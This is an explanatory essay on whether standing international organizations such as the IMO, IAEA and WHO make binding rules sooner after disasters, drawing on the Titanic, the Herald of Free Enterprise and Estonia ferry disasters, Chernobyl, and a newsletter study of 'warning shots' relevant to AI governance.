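# International organizations and binding rules after disasters: shipping, nuclear power, aviation, health and AI

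## The claim, and how international organizations make binding rules

Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments negotiated and adopted two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. They adopted no binding convention in response to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread from Ukraine to company networks in many countries.

International law has no legislature, so apart from custom, a rule binds a state only if the state has consented to it, either by ratifying a treaty (giving formal consent to be bound) or by joining an organization whose procedures can produce new rules later. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which covers shipping, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) are permanent bodies based on this kind of consent. Each has member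 states, regular meetings and a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare drafts and convene experts. Governments also write a great deal of soft law, meaning guidelines, declarations and action plans that carry no legal obligation, and after some disasters they write only soft law.

One explanation of the contrast between Chernobyl and NotPetya is that nuclear power had a standing organization and cybersecurity did not. The testable claim is that, among disasters of similar severity and cross-border reach, states adopt binding rules more often and sooner where a standing organization already covers the subject. "Sooner" can refer to adoption, the vote or consensus that fixes a text without yet binding anyone, or to entry into force, the date from which the rule binds the states that have accepted it. Entry into force can come many years after adoption, or never. A fair comparison therefore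 needs the dates of the disaster, adoption and entry into force, and some knowledge of whether a draft already existed when the disaster happened.

### What a standing organization may supply

An organization's mandate is the range of subjects on which its members allow it to act. A mandate that covers a problem avoids a dispute over who should handle it, and also determines which legal tools are available. WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) empowers the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, to adopt treaties on any matter within the organization's competence. The Assembly can also adopt regulations, which take effect much faster, but only on five listed subjects, including quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease.

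An existing international organization also already has a way to convene its members. When governments call an ad hoc conference, a diplomatic meeting to write one treaty, someone has to host it, decide whom to invite and get agreement on how to vote. The World Health Assembly meets every year under existing rules, and the Executive Board or a majority of members can demand a special session.

International organizations also have experts and drafts. IMO's *Conventions*, the organization's account of how it makes treaties, describes standing committees on maritime safety, the marine environment and legal questions, where members discuss developments in the industry and can propose a new convention or an amendment at any time. A government that wants a new rule after a shipwreck can take its proposal to people who have worked for years on related rules, and sometimes on the same rule.

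An organization's mandate, membership and expertise all shorten the time it takes to adopt a rule, while a procedure for changing existing rules shortens the time between adoption and entry into force.

Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, give a general account of why governments fund such bodies. They start from the view that states use organizations to achieve their own ends, and single out two properties that make them useful: centralization and independence. Centralization means a stable structure with staff who handle common business, so that states need not build one for each problem. Independence means some freedom to act apart from any single government. The WHO's constitution, for example, bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. A state can more easily accept a draft from an independent secretariat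 than one from a rival's foreign ministry. Abbott and Snidal also examine power and disputes over who gains, so their account does not treat organizations as simply neutral problem-solvers.

### Three routes to a binding rule

If an organization with 150 members adopts a text on 1 January 2030, how soon the text binds anyone depends heavily on its legal form.

If the text is a new treaty, governments must ratify it one by one, usually through their parliaments. Suppose a treaty among 150 states requires 50 ratifications, and ten states ratify each year. After five years it enters into force for the 50 that have ratified, and the other 100 have no obligations under it until they ratify too. An organization can put some pressure on its members to accept a treaty. WHO members, for example, undertake to act on a newly adopted convention within 18 months and must state their reasons if they don't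 accept it, but they remain free to refuse.

Amending an existing treaty used to be slower still. Older conventions commonly required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, which IMO points out was normally more acceptances than the convention had needed to enter into force. In the example, with all 150 members now parties, the amendment would need 100 acceptances and, at ten a year, would enter into force in 2040. Amendments to founding treaties that still work this way have had similar delays. WHO members voted in May 1998 to enlarge the Executive Board from 32 seats to 34, and the change entered into force in September 2005, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*. An amendment to write a committee on port and border formalities into IMO's founding convention took from November 1991 to December 2008, by the dates in i-law's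 *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*.

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. Under the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, an amendment to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted after two years, a period the Maritime Safety Committee can cut to one. The amendment is blocked if more than one third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. With 150 parties, more than one third would be at least 51 governments. Far fewer could reach half the tonnage, since a few states register very large fleets. IMO amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

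The third route is a regulation with an opt-out. The WHO's regulations bind every member after due notice, except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. Under SOLAS's tacit acceptance, enough objections stop an amendment for everybody, whereas a state that rejects a WHO regulation exempts only itself. Members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on disease outbreaks, on 1 June 2024 and received formal notice on 19 September 2024. The changes were due to take effect on 19 September 2025, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a page of Bahrain's Ministry of Health. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. An earlier round of amendments had longer limits of 18 months for rejection and 24 months for taking effect, according to a WHO notice published by the Government of Canada.

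For the imaginary organization, using the IMO's usual timing and the WHO's current limits, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | States that must act after adoption | What can stop the rule | In force | States it then binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty needing 50 ratifications | 50 | Too few ratifications | January 2035 | 50 |
| Amendment by tacit acceptance | None | 51 objections, or objectors with half the tonnage | Mid-2031 to January 2032 | 150 if none objects |
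| Regulation with an opt-out | None | Nothing; each rejection frees one state | January 2031 | 138 if 12 reject |

Under the faster procedures, governments that don't object are treated as having consented, and they have agreed to this only within limits. Tacit acceptance can be used only to amend an existing treaty, and in SOLAS it covers most of the technical annexes. The WHO's opt-out procedure covers only its five subjects. When a disaster exposes a problem outside those limits, governments have to ratify any new binding rules, even if the organization is a century old.

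A fast process also does not guarantee that every country joins. The United States rejected the 2024 health amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, according to the US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). A few other countries also rejected them, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty, according to South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. South Centre contrasts the amendments with the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which needs ratification. WHO reports that the Assembly adopted that treaty on 20 May 2025. In November 2026 members were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines, and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The legal route explains only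 part of the treaty's slower progress, since sharing vaccines also costs more than reporting outbreaks.

### The study of warning shots

*When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?*, from the AI geopolitics newsletter The Option Space, most directly addresses when disasters lead to international agreements. Written with AI accidents in mind, it examines events that make an extreme future risk vivid to politicians and the public. Its main historical cases are the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and COVID-19, with the earlier SARS and Ebola outbreaks as background.

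From these the authors draw five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

- institutional capacity, meaning a body with technical expertise and the standing to convene governments
- clear attribution of the harm to a cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political alignment among the states that matter
- available solutions that governments can put to use quickly

The list is based on a framework from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when, for a brief period, a problem is recognized, a workable proposal exists, the politics are favourable, and somebody is ready to push the proposal through.

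The Three Mile Island accident caused no cross-border harm. Very little radiation escaped, although about 140,000 people left their homes. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident exposed weaknesses in American regulation that the United States could fix itself. The IAEA reassessed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending expert teams to review plants when governments asked. No treaty followed, even though a standing organization with the right mandate already existed, so having such an organization is not enough to produce one. The case is only weak evidence against the claim, because the claim compares disasters with similar cross-border reach.

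The ozone case is harder to fit to the claim. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed in 1974 that common industrial gases called CFCs destroy ozone. Industry successfully lobbied against regulation for the next ten years, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased the gases out, in 1987. According to The Option Space, the ozone hole had by then made the problem urgent, the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, and the Reagan administration had come round to a strong treaty. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), brokered the compromises. UNEP's preparation probably helped once the politics had shifted, but UNEP had existed throughout those thirteen years, so its existence cannot explain the shift.

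According to the paper, the two conventions that followed Chernobyl would probably have taken years without the IAEA. Having just caused the accident, the Soviet Union might have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments, and they might have distrusted one called by Moscow. But the Soviet Union was already an IAEA member and knew the procedures. The IAEA also had experts whom both blocs trusted and staff who could draft a treaty. In the paper's assessment, the alternatives were all inadequate. Vetoes could have paralysed the Security Council, the General Assembly lacked nuclear expertise, UNEP did not deal with reactor operations, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union.

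This argument is persuasive about the difficulty of convening the parties but weaker about the number of years needed. The Option Space cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, negotiated from 1973 to 1982, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states first took up in 1949 and adopted in 1969. (The Option Space says the Vienna Convention entered into force in 1969, but it did so in 1980.) As the paper concedes, both are much larger documents than an agreement to warn neighbouring countries about radiation. It also mentions the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated through a fast-track process in 14 months, longer than five months but only just over a year.

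The paper makes modest claims for its method. It uses cases chosen because they were well documented and often cited in debates about AI, states that its conditions "overlap messily", and offers a "rough map" rather than a predictive model. All four main cases already had a relevant international body, so the presence of one cannot explain why their outcomes differed. The closest case without one is the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which was not a disaster and led to declarations and national institutes but no binding agreement. The paper also treats the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, after SARS, as a change within existing frameworks rather than a new binding treaty. That is correct, but the revised regulations do bind states, so a count of new treaties alone leaves out the amendments and regulations through which standing organizations act fastest.

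### Does the organization cause the rule, or only mark agreement?

Abbott and Snidal start from the premise that states use organizations for their own ends, which leads to the main objection to the claim. If governments build organizations where their interests already coincide, then fields with an organization will produce more binding rules because governments were already willing to agree to them, even if the organization adds nothing.

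The objection applies an argument that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties despite little enforcement, and who had concluded that enforcement matters little. They imagined a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the board has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district with no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to see broken, so a good record of compliance may reflect undemanding treaties.

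To allow for this, Downs and his co-authors measure what they call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff and can punish cheating by suspending their agreement for a time. A threat to suspend it for two periods can sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. If each period counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

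They studied compliance and did not test whether organizations speed up rules after disasters, but the same selection problem applies here. Rules also differ in depth. A duty to report an accident requires much less of a government than a duty to let inspectors shut its plants. If governments adopt the first in months and never adopt the second, counting binding rules will overstate what the organization that hosted the talks achieved.

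Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, applies a version of this rival explanation to AI. It argues that the obstacle is the interests of the leading states, because countries chasing growth do not want regulation and geopolitical rivals do not trust each other to honour limits on military uses. On this view, better-designed summits will not change that, and rapid progress may have to wait until inaction does too much harm. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen then. If interests are the whole obstacle, a severe enough disaster should bring a treaty quickly with or without an organization, whereas if organizations matter as well, even willing governments without one would lose time looking for a forum, a draft and people they all trust.

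Shipping offers some evidence that willingness is not enough. IMO members adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but IMO reports that none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Governments had to put them all into a new convention in 1974, which included tacit acceptance, and amendments have entered into force far faster since. The subject and the organization were the same and the membership was similar, so the change in procedure is a much more plausible explanation than a sudden rise in enthusiasm for ship safety. This is good evidence that procedure affects whether and how quickly adopted amendments enter into force, at least for technical rules. It leaves open whether an organization makes governments adopt a text in the first place.

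Comparing how the same organization responded to two disasters helps answer that question, because its mandate, staff and most of its members stay the same. If one disaster leads to a treaty and the other to an action plan, something other than the organization explains the difference, perhaps the politics or the harm. The IAEA dealt with Chernobyl and Fukushima, which both received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, and the WHO has dealt with several epidemics.

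Another approach is to compare one field before and after it had an international organization. Shipping allows this because governments were writing treaties on ship safety long before the IMO came into existence in 1958. The comparison is difficult because the disasters are decades apart, and communications, trade and the number of independent states all changed in between.

Cross-border disasters in fields with no international organization are the hardest to interpret. If a binding treaty quickly followed one, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The lack of a treaty would be only weak evidence for it, because governments that do not want rules will not have built a body to write them either. It is also common for disasters to produce no joint rules. *Natural Disasters, Nuclear Disasters, and Global Governance* (Feldman and Fish, 2015) found that governments generally manage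 disasters alone and case by case. Existing institutions can make joint rules easier to create, according to Feldman and Fish, but do not ensure that anyone carries them out. For example, members of the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR signed a protocol on environmental emergencies, but only Argentina and Paraguay had ratified it when Feldman and Fish wrote. When a disaster leads to no treaty, it therefore matters whether any government proposed one. If a draft had wide support but stalled because governments could not agree where to negotiate it, that would suggest the missing organization mattered. If no government even proposed a rule, the missing organization is probably the lesser part of the explanation.

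## Ship safety before and after the IMO: the Titanic and the ferry disasters

When the Titanic sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people, shipping had no standing international organization, so Britain called an ad hoc conference. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913. They signed the first version of SOLAS, the ship safety convention, on 20 January 1914, about two months after the talks began and 21 months after the sinking.

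The delegates split the work among six committees, whose subjects included radio, ship construction, shipping lanes, ice warnings and life-saving equipment, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. Lord Mersey, the judge who had led the official British inquiry into the sinking, headed the British delegation, so the conference could draw on the inquiry's findings.

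The convention, in 73 articles, required ships to carry lifeboat places and lifejackets for everyone on board, which the Titanic had not done, and crews to hold drills before and during each voyage. Every ship needed a radiotelegraph, and ships in the first two classes had to keep a continuous radio watch. Inspectors would check ships during construction and regularly afterwards, and ships would need a new certificate each year. An international patrol would warn ships of icebergs and recommend safe routes around them.

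The First World War kept the convention from ever entering into force, according to IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements*. Only five of the 13 countries ratified it (Great Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden). Britain did so on 30 December 1914, five months into the war, and reserved the right to put off enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended. The case is weak evidence on whether treaties from ad hoc conferences tend to fail, because we can't tell how fast the other governments would have ratified in peacetime.

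The next convention took over some of the fire safety rules, but it did not come until 1929, and the one after it came in 1948. Each time, governments had to call a conference, agree on a complete new treaty and ratify it. No permanent body had the job of keeping the rules up to date between conferences.

### A standing organization that could not change its rules

Several countries had proposed a permanent maritime body in the nineteenth century. Part of the case for one was commercial, because each maritime power set its own standards and shipowners who spent money on safety lost business to competitors who did not, as IMO recalled on the sixtieth anniversary of its founding convention. A United Nations conference in Geneva adopted that convention on 6 March 1948, after less than three weeks of meetings. Japan supplied the last of the 21 required ratifications on 17 March 1958, according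 to the journal note *Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization*. That was IMO's original name, usually shortened to IMCO. Its members first met in 1959, and the organization's mandate later grew, notably after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled its oil in 1967.

The 1948 version of SOLAS, in a text held by the National Library of New Zealand, gave the task of circulating amendments to "the Organization", which would not exist for another ten years. An amendment would take effect twelve months after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, including two thirds of the governments on the Maritime Safety Committee. SOLAS 1960 kept both requirements, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*.

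This rule blocked all six rounds of amendments between 1966 and 1973. A government that did nothing had the same effect as one that refused. Most of the amendments were technical, and a busy ministry had little reason to hurry a change in ship equipment through national procedures. New parties made the problem worse. With 60 parties, an amendment needed 40 acceptances. If another 30 states joined and took no action on it, it needed 60, although nobody had objected.

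Even changing the organization's name took more than six years. Members voted in 1975 to drop "Consultative" and become the International Maritime Organization, and corrected the amendment in 1977. The change did not take effect until 22 May 1982, according to the United Nations, because two thirds of the members had to accept it explicitly.

### How tacit acceptance works in SOLAS

Governments solved the problem for ship safety with a new convention in 1974. Article VIII lets them amend most of its technical rules as follows.

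1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates the text at least six months before the vote.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee meets in an expanded form that includes every party to SOLAS, whether or not it belongs to the IMO. Two thirds of the parties present and voting must approve the text. A special conference of the parties can also adopt amendments.
3. The parties then have two years in which to object, or as little as one if the committee so decides.
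4. The amendment fails if the objectors exceed a third of the parties or register at least half of world tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted.
5. Six months later it enters into force for every party except those that objected.

The shortest possible interval between adoption and entry into force is therefore about 18 months, and the standard one is two and a half years.

SOLAS had 128 parties at the start of 1997. Suppose that 30 of them actively support an amendment, ten object and 88 never reply. Under the 1960 rule, the amendment would have failed because it needed 86 acceptances. Under Article VIII, it takes 43 objections to block the amendment, so it enters into force and binds the 118 states that did not object. It would fail only if the ten objectors registered half of the world's shipping. This exception protects the states that would have to apply the rule to the most ships.

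SOLAS 1974 was itself a new treaty that governments had to ratify, and it entered into force only in 1980. Two thirds of the parties must still explicitly accept changes to its main articles or to the general chapter on surveys and certificates.

### Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow door open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized just outside the port, killing 193 people.

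Ferries of this kind, called roll-on/roll-off or ro-ro ships, are unusually vulnerable to flooding. Vehicles drive on at one end and off at the other, so the vehicle deck can't be divided by bulkheads, the fixed walls that confine water to one compartment in a conventional hull. Water that gets onto the deck runs to the lower side and tips the ship further. IMO (1997) cites Lloyd's Register figures showing that passenger ro-ro ships were no more likely to be lost than other ships, but accounted for 1,544 of the 4,583 lives lost in accidents at sea between 1989 and 1994.

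Britain reported on the accident at the Maritime Safety Committee's regular meeting, seven weeks after the capsizing. *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* (Sharma, 2025) uses the IMO's archives to trace what happened next. Britain circulated draft amendments in July, sent the full inquiry report in September, offered to pay for extra committee sessions and put a million pounds into research on ferry stability. The IMO provided the meetings and the procedure, but Britain, which had a strong reason to act, did the drafting and provided much of the money.

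The committee adopted a first set of amendments in April 1988, 13 months after the disaster. The amendments required indicators on the bridge for any door that could cause major flooding if left open, a way to detect leaks through those doors, and emergency lighting that would work for three hours at any angle. The committee used its power to shorten the objection period, and the amendments entered into force on 22 October 1989. That was the first time it had brought an amendment into force in less than two years.

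A second set followed in October 1988, at a special session that Britain had requested and paid for. It required crews to lock cargo doors before sailing and keep them locked until the next berth. It also included a new stability standard, SOLAS 90, which limited how far a damaged passenger ship could heel over after flooding. Work on this standard had begun after the ferry European Gateway capsized in a collision in 1982, killing five people, and the Herald disaster brought its adoption forward.

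The first set of rules passed sooner, although the second was the one already in draft before the disaster, so having a draft doesn't explain the difference. Low cost more likely explains why both passed easily. Door indicators are cheap, and the stability standard applied only to ships built after 29 April 1990, so it didn't require any owner to rebuild a ship.

Britain proposed extending SOLAS 90 to existing ferries, with a phase-in from 1994 to 2004. British estimates put the average cost at £650,000 a ship. In April 1992 every government except those of Britain and Ireland preferred a weaker version, spread over 11 years. In 1993 Britain negotiated an agreement that applied the full standard to existing ferries on most routes between its ports and the Continent.

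### From "sloppiness" to a management code

The British inquiry had also blamed the company that ran the Herald. Lord Justice Sheen, who chaired the inquiry, described its management failures as "the disease of sloppiness", a phrase that IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* repeats. In December 1987 Britain proposed a SOLAS chapter on the role of managers ashore. Each shipping company would have to name a person on land responsible for monitoring the safety of its ships, and each ship would carry an operating manual.

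Other governments were interested but not ready to accept a binding rule. In October 1988 the committee decided that a binding chapter was premature. A year later the IMO's Assembly adopted voluntary guidelines on safe management, which left out the named person Britain wanted. Some members argued that companies differed too much for one arrangement to suit them all.

In April 1990 a fire on the ferry Scandinavian Star, sailing between Norway and Denmark, killed about 160 people. The next month, Norway told the committee that the guidelines needed to become mandatory. The Norwegian inquiry reported that British officials felt other countries had treated the lessons of the Herald as relevant only to Britain. In May 1991 the Nordic countries proposed a binding chapter with outside checks on companies, and a working group accepted the named person and the operating documents.

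The legal questions took longer to settle. Japan and Greece argued in 1992 that SOLAS regulated ships and was the wrong place for rules on private companies. Greece also doubted that a government could verify the management of a company based in another country. The IMO Assembly adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code as a recommendation in November 1993, and a SOLAS conference agreed in May 1994 to make it mandatory. The requirement took effect for passenger ships, tankers and several other types on 1 July 1998, and for the remaining cargo ships four years later.

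Sharma concludes that the Scandinavian Star disaster did more than the Herald disaster to make the code binding, and argues that the rules could not have become mandatory without it. The timing supports the first claim, since governments accepted in 1991 what they had refused in 1988 and 1989. The second claim is harder to establish, because the IMO's environment committee was also asking for mandatory management rules for oil tankers by November 1990, and many shipping companies were already adopting general quality-management standards.

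In response to the Herald accident, the same organization, using the same amendment procedure, took 31 months to make rules on doors binding and more than 11 years to make rules on management binding. Door indicators required a few pieces of equipment, while the management code required companies to reorganize how they worked and governments to audit them. This contrast is more useful for assessing the claim about standing organizations than the question of which fire or flood mattered most.

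### Estonia and the limits of global agreement

On 28 September 1994, heavy seas tore the outer bow door off the ferry Estonia in the northern Baltic. Water collected on the car deck, and the ship rolled over and sank in the early morning, when most passengers were asleep. The disaster killed 852 people, more than four times as many as died on the Herald.

Six days after the *Estonia* sank, the IMO's Secretary-General, William O'Neil, proposed a full review of ferry safety. The Maritime Safety Committee approved a panel of experts in December 1994, and governments and industry lent the specialists at their own expense. By May 1995 the committee had the panel's recommendations and had scheduled a conference for November. According to the foreword of JAIC's *Estonia* (1998), the accident commission run jointly by Estonia, Finland and Sweden delivered its final report in December 1997, two years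 after the conference had adopted new rules.

The panel identified water on the vehicle deck as the greatest danger to a ro-ro ship. British research had found that SOLAS 90 gave adequate protection in waves up to 1.5 metres high, and the panel wanted ferries to survive in rougher seas. It proposed that ferries meet the SOLAS 90 standard even with up to 50 centimetres of water on the deck, and that existing ships be required to comply over several years. The panel had instructions to consider even unlikely accidents if their consequences would be unacceptable, and it had no time for a cost-benefit analysis.

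Britain estimated that bringing its fleet up to SOLAS 90 would cost £23.55 million, and that the water-on-deck requirement would add £28.55 million. Including lost revenue, the stricter standard would cost a British international ferry about 5 percent of its gross annual revenue. The Independent reported that France and several other European countries were resisting radical changes. At the November conference, some governments said many of their ships would have to be scrapped, and several argued that the seas in their regions did not justify the expense.

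The conference gave up on a global water-on-deck rule but agreed unanimously to apply the full SOLAS 90 standard to existing ferries, with deadlines between 1998 and 2005. Britain had asked for nearly the same thing in 1992, but only Ireland had supported it. The organization and its procedure had not changed in those three and a half years, so the sinking of the Estonia is the obvious explanation for the reversal. The stricter water-on-deck proposal may also have made SOLAS 90 look like a reasonable compromise.

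On the water-on-deck rule, the conference adopted a resolution allowing two or more governments to set stricter stability requirements for ferries on scheduled routes between their ports. An annex to the resolution set the 50-centimetre standard as the upper limit for these requirements, and the resolution required governments to let other interested states join the negotiations. Sweden then invited its neighbours to a regional conference. On 28 February 1996 eight countries concluded the Stockholm Agreement. The European Commission (2002) lists them as Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The agreement entered into force on 1 April 1997 and gave existing ferries until October 2002 to comply.

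An ad hoc conference in Stockholm therefore achieved what the IMO could not, only three months later. The IMO had helped considerably, because one of its panels had written the technical standard and one of its resolutions had settled the legal basis. Ferries also suit regional rules because they sail fixed routes between known ports. Eight governments could cover all the scheduled crossings between them, but not the routes of cargo ships that trade worldwide.

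The regional rule later spread through another standing organization, the European Union, which adopted a directive in April 2003 extending the agreement to other European ports, according to the British shipping notice *Agreement Concerning Specific Stability Requirements for Ro-Ro Passenger Ships*. France, Italy and Spain were not among the eight signatories, but as EU members they now had to apply it. The directive has remained in force through several revisions, and a proposal for a consolidated version was before the Council of the European Union in 2026.

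### Comparing the two periods

| Disaster | Rule | Draft before the disaster | Adopted | In force | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, April 1912 | SOLAS 1914 | None known | January 1914 | Never | None |
| Herald, March 1987 | Door indicators, emergency lighting | None known | April 1988 | October 1989 | SOLAS parties |
| Herald, March 1987 | SOLAS 90 for new ships | Yes, begun after a 1982 capsizing | October 1988 | April 1990 | SOLAS parties |
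| Herald, March 1987, and Scandinavian Star, April 1990 | ISM Code | A voluntary industry code from 1982 | May 1994 | July 1998 | SOLAS parties |
| Estonia, September 1994 | SOLAS 90 for existing ferries | Yes, the British proposal of 1992 | November 1995 | July 1997 | SOLAS parties |
| Estonia, September 1994 | Stockholm Agreement | None known; an IMO panel wrote the standard in 1995 | February 1996 | April 1997 | Eight states at first |

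Governments adopted their first rules 21 months after the Titanic, 13 months after the Herald and 14 months after the Estonia. The advantage of having an organization is smaller than the claim might suggest, and this comparison overstates it, because the delegates of 1914 wrote a whole treaty, with rules on subjects from radio to hull inspection, while the IMO's members were adding to an existing convention. The main maritime states could write a treaty without a standing body when they wanted one.

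The difference is much larger between disasters. New versions of SOLAS came 15, 19 and 12 years apart before 1974. From April 1988 to November 1995, governments adopted at least nine sets of amendments relevant to ferries or passenger ships, and under tacit acceptance none of them needed a new round of ratifications. Two world wars account for some of the earlier delay, and not every later amendment responded to an accident. Still, it is hard to imagine governments calling nine diplomatic conferences on passenger ships in under eight years.

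The organization alone did not produce that pace. IMCO already had a secretariat, a safety committee and a clear mandate when all six rounds of amendments to SOLAS 1960 failed to enter into force. The ad hoc conferences of 1929 and 1948 had done better, since their conventions entered into force. The amendments are stronger evidence than the 1914 convention because they failed six times in a row without a world war intervening.

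Tacit acceptance applies only after a text has been adopted, so it could not have saved the 50-centimetre rule, which failed before that point. The procedure may even make governments more careful about what they adopt. Under the 1960 rule, a delegation could vote for an expensive amendment and then never accept it. Under Article VIII, a government that stays silent is bound, so one that dislikes the cost has a good reason to oppose the text at the conference. Most of the rules that went through quickly after the ferry disasters were cheap or applied only to future ships. This fits the warning from Downs and his co-authors that a count of agreements can conceal how little each one demands.

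SOLAS does not cover ferries that sail only on domestic or inland routes, however many people they carry. The IMO has experts on these ships but no binding convention to amend. According to the IMO's *Safety of ro-ro ferries*, it has developed voluntary standards for them, and in January 2006 it signed a memorandum on technical cooperation with the ferry industry's trade association.

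## Nuclear accidents: the IAEA after Chernobyl and after Fukushima

Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only two nuclear accidents with the highest severity rating, and the IAEA had the mandate and the experts both times. Governments adopted two binding conventions after Chernobyl, but after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 they adopted only a non-binding action plan and, later, a non-binding declaration. The drafters of the 1986 conventions could use many clauses that the IAEA had already worked out after a smaller accident.

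### Guidelines after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to no treaty, but it revived the idea of a multilateral agreement under which states would help each other after a nuclear accident. The IAEA had worked on such an agreement in the mid-1960s, but by 1967 its Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency between its yearly General Conferences, considered it unattainable. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of papers published jointly by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, describes this history. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had already concluded their own assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963.

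After Three Mile Island, the Board added emergency assistance to the agency's safety programme. The United States proposed a treaty in 1981, and together with the Netherlands and Sweden it asked the IAEA to convene government representatives to draft one. Of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire in 1982, 44 indicated that they might not be prepared to deal with a major radiation accident alone. But the Board's resolution of February 1982 only asked experts to study the best way of responding. Members saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected it to take a long time, so they chose to write advisory rules first, which might later serve as the basis for a treaty.

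Experts from 22 member states met in April 1983 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). Another group, from 19 member states including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984. Its work became the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which covers when and how a country should warn its neighbours. Both documents only offered model terms for agreements between governments.

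Between 1979 and 1985 the IAEA produced only soft law, although it had a mandate, a secretariat, willing experts and a treaty proposal from one of its most powerful members. The American delegate recalled in August 1986 that other governments had not been ready for conventions until a few months earlier.

### Five months in 1986

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation on 28 April, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden pressed it to, according to The Option Space. By then fallout was spreading across Europe.

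In early May, Australia pressed for agreements on notification and assistance. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, and West Germany urged the IAEA to hold special sessions of its Board and General Conference. On 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, the Board decided to convene government experts to draft the two agreements.

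The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report on the talks, lists participants from 62 states and ten international organizations. They worked from the secretariat's drafts, split into three working groups and approved both texts by consensus on the last day. The General Conference adopted the conventions at a special session on 26 September.

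The Soviet Union did not disclose the full extent of the disaster until 25 August, ten days after the experts had finished drafting. The experts could work without that information because a duty to warn other countries does not depend on why a reactor exploded, though they would have needed the technical findings to write a treaty on reactor design.

The Early Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the Assistance Convention on 26 February 1987. Each needed only three states to consent, which a government could do by signing, unless it stated that its signature was subject to ratification. Three states consented by signing on the day the notification treaty opened for signature, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and it took effect thirty days later.

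The Argentine delegate objected that a government's silence about ratification would create legal obligations, and that the small number of states required for entry into force was a worrying sign of the interests behind the treaty. The low threshold also makes entry into force six months after the explosion less impressive than it looks, since the convention bound only a handful of states at first. If it had required 50 ratifications, like the imaginary treaty in the earlier example, it would have entered into force later with the same text and the same political support.

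### What the drafters took from the guidelines

The preamble of the Assistance Convention acknowledges the IAEA's earlier guidelines, and a comparison of the texts shows how much the drafters used them.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| When to warn | A release that may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Almost the same wording |
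| What to report | Facility, time and nature of the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, monitoring results, protective measures | The same items, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Control of foreign teams | The requesting state has overall control; the helpers name a team leader | The same |
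| Costs of assistance | The requesting state pays unless both sides agree otherwise | Assistance may be free or reimbursed by agreement |
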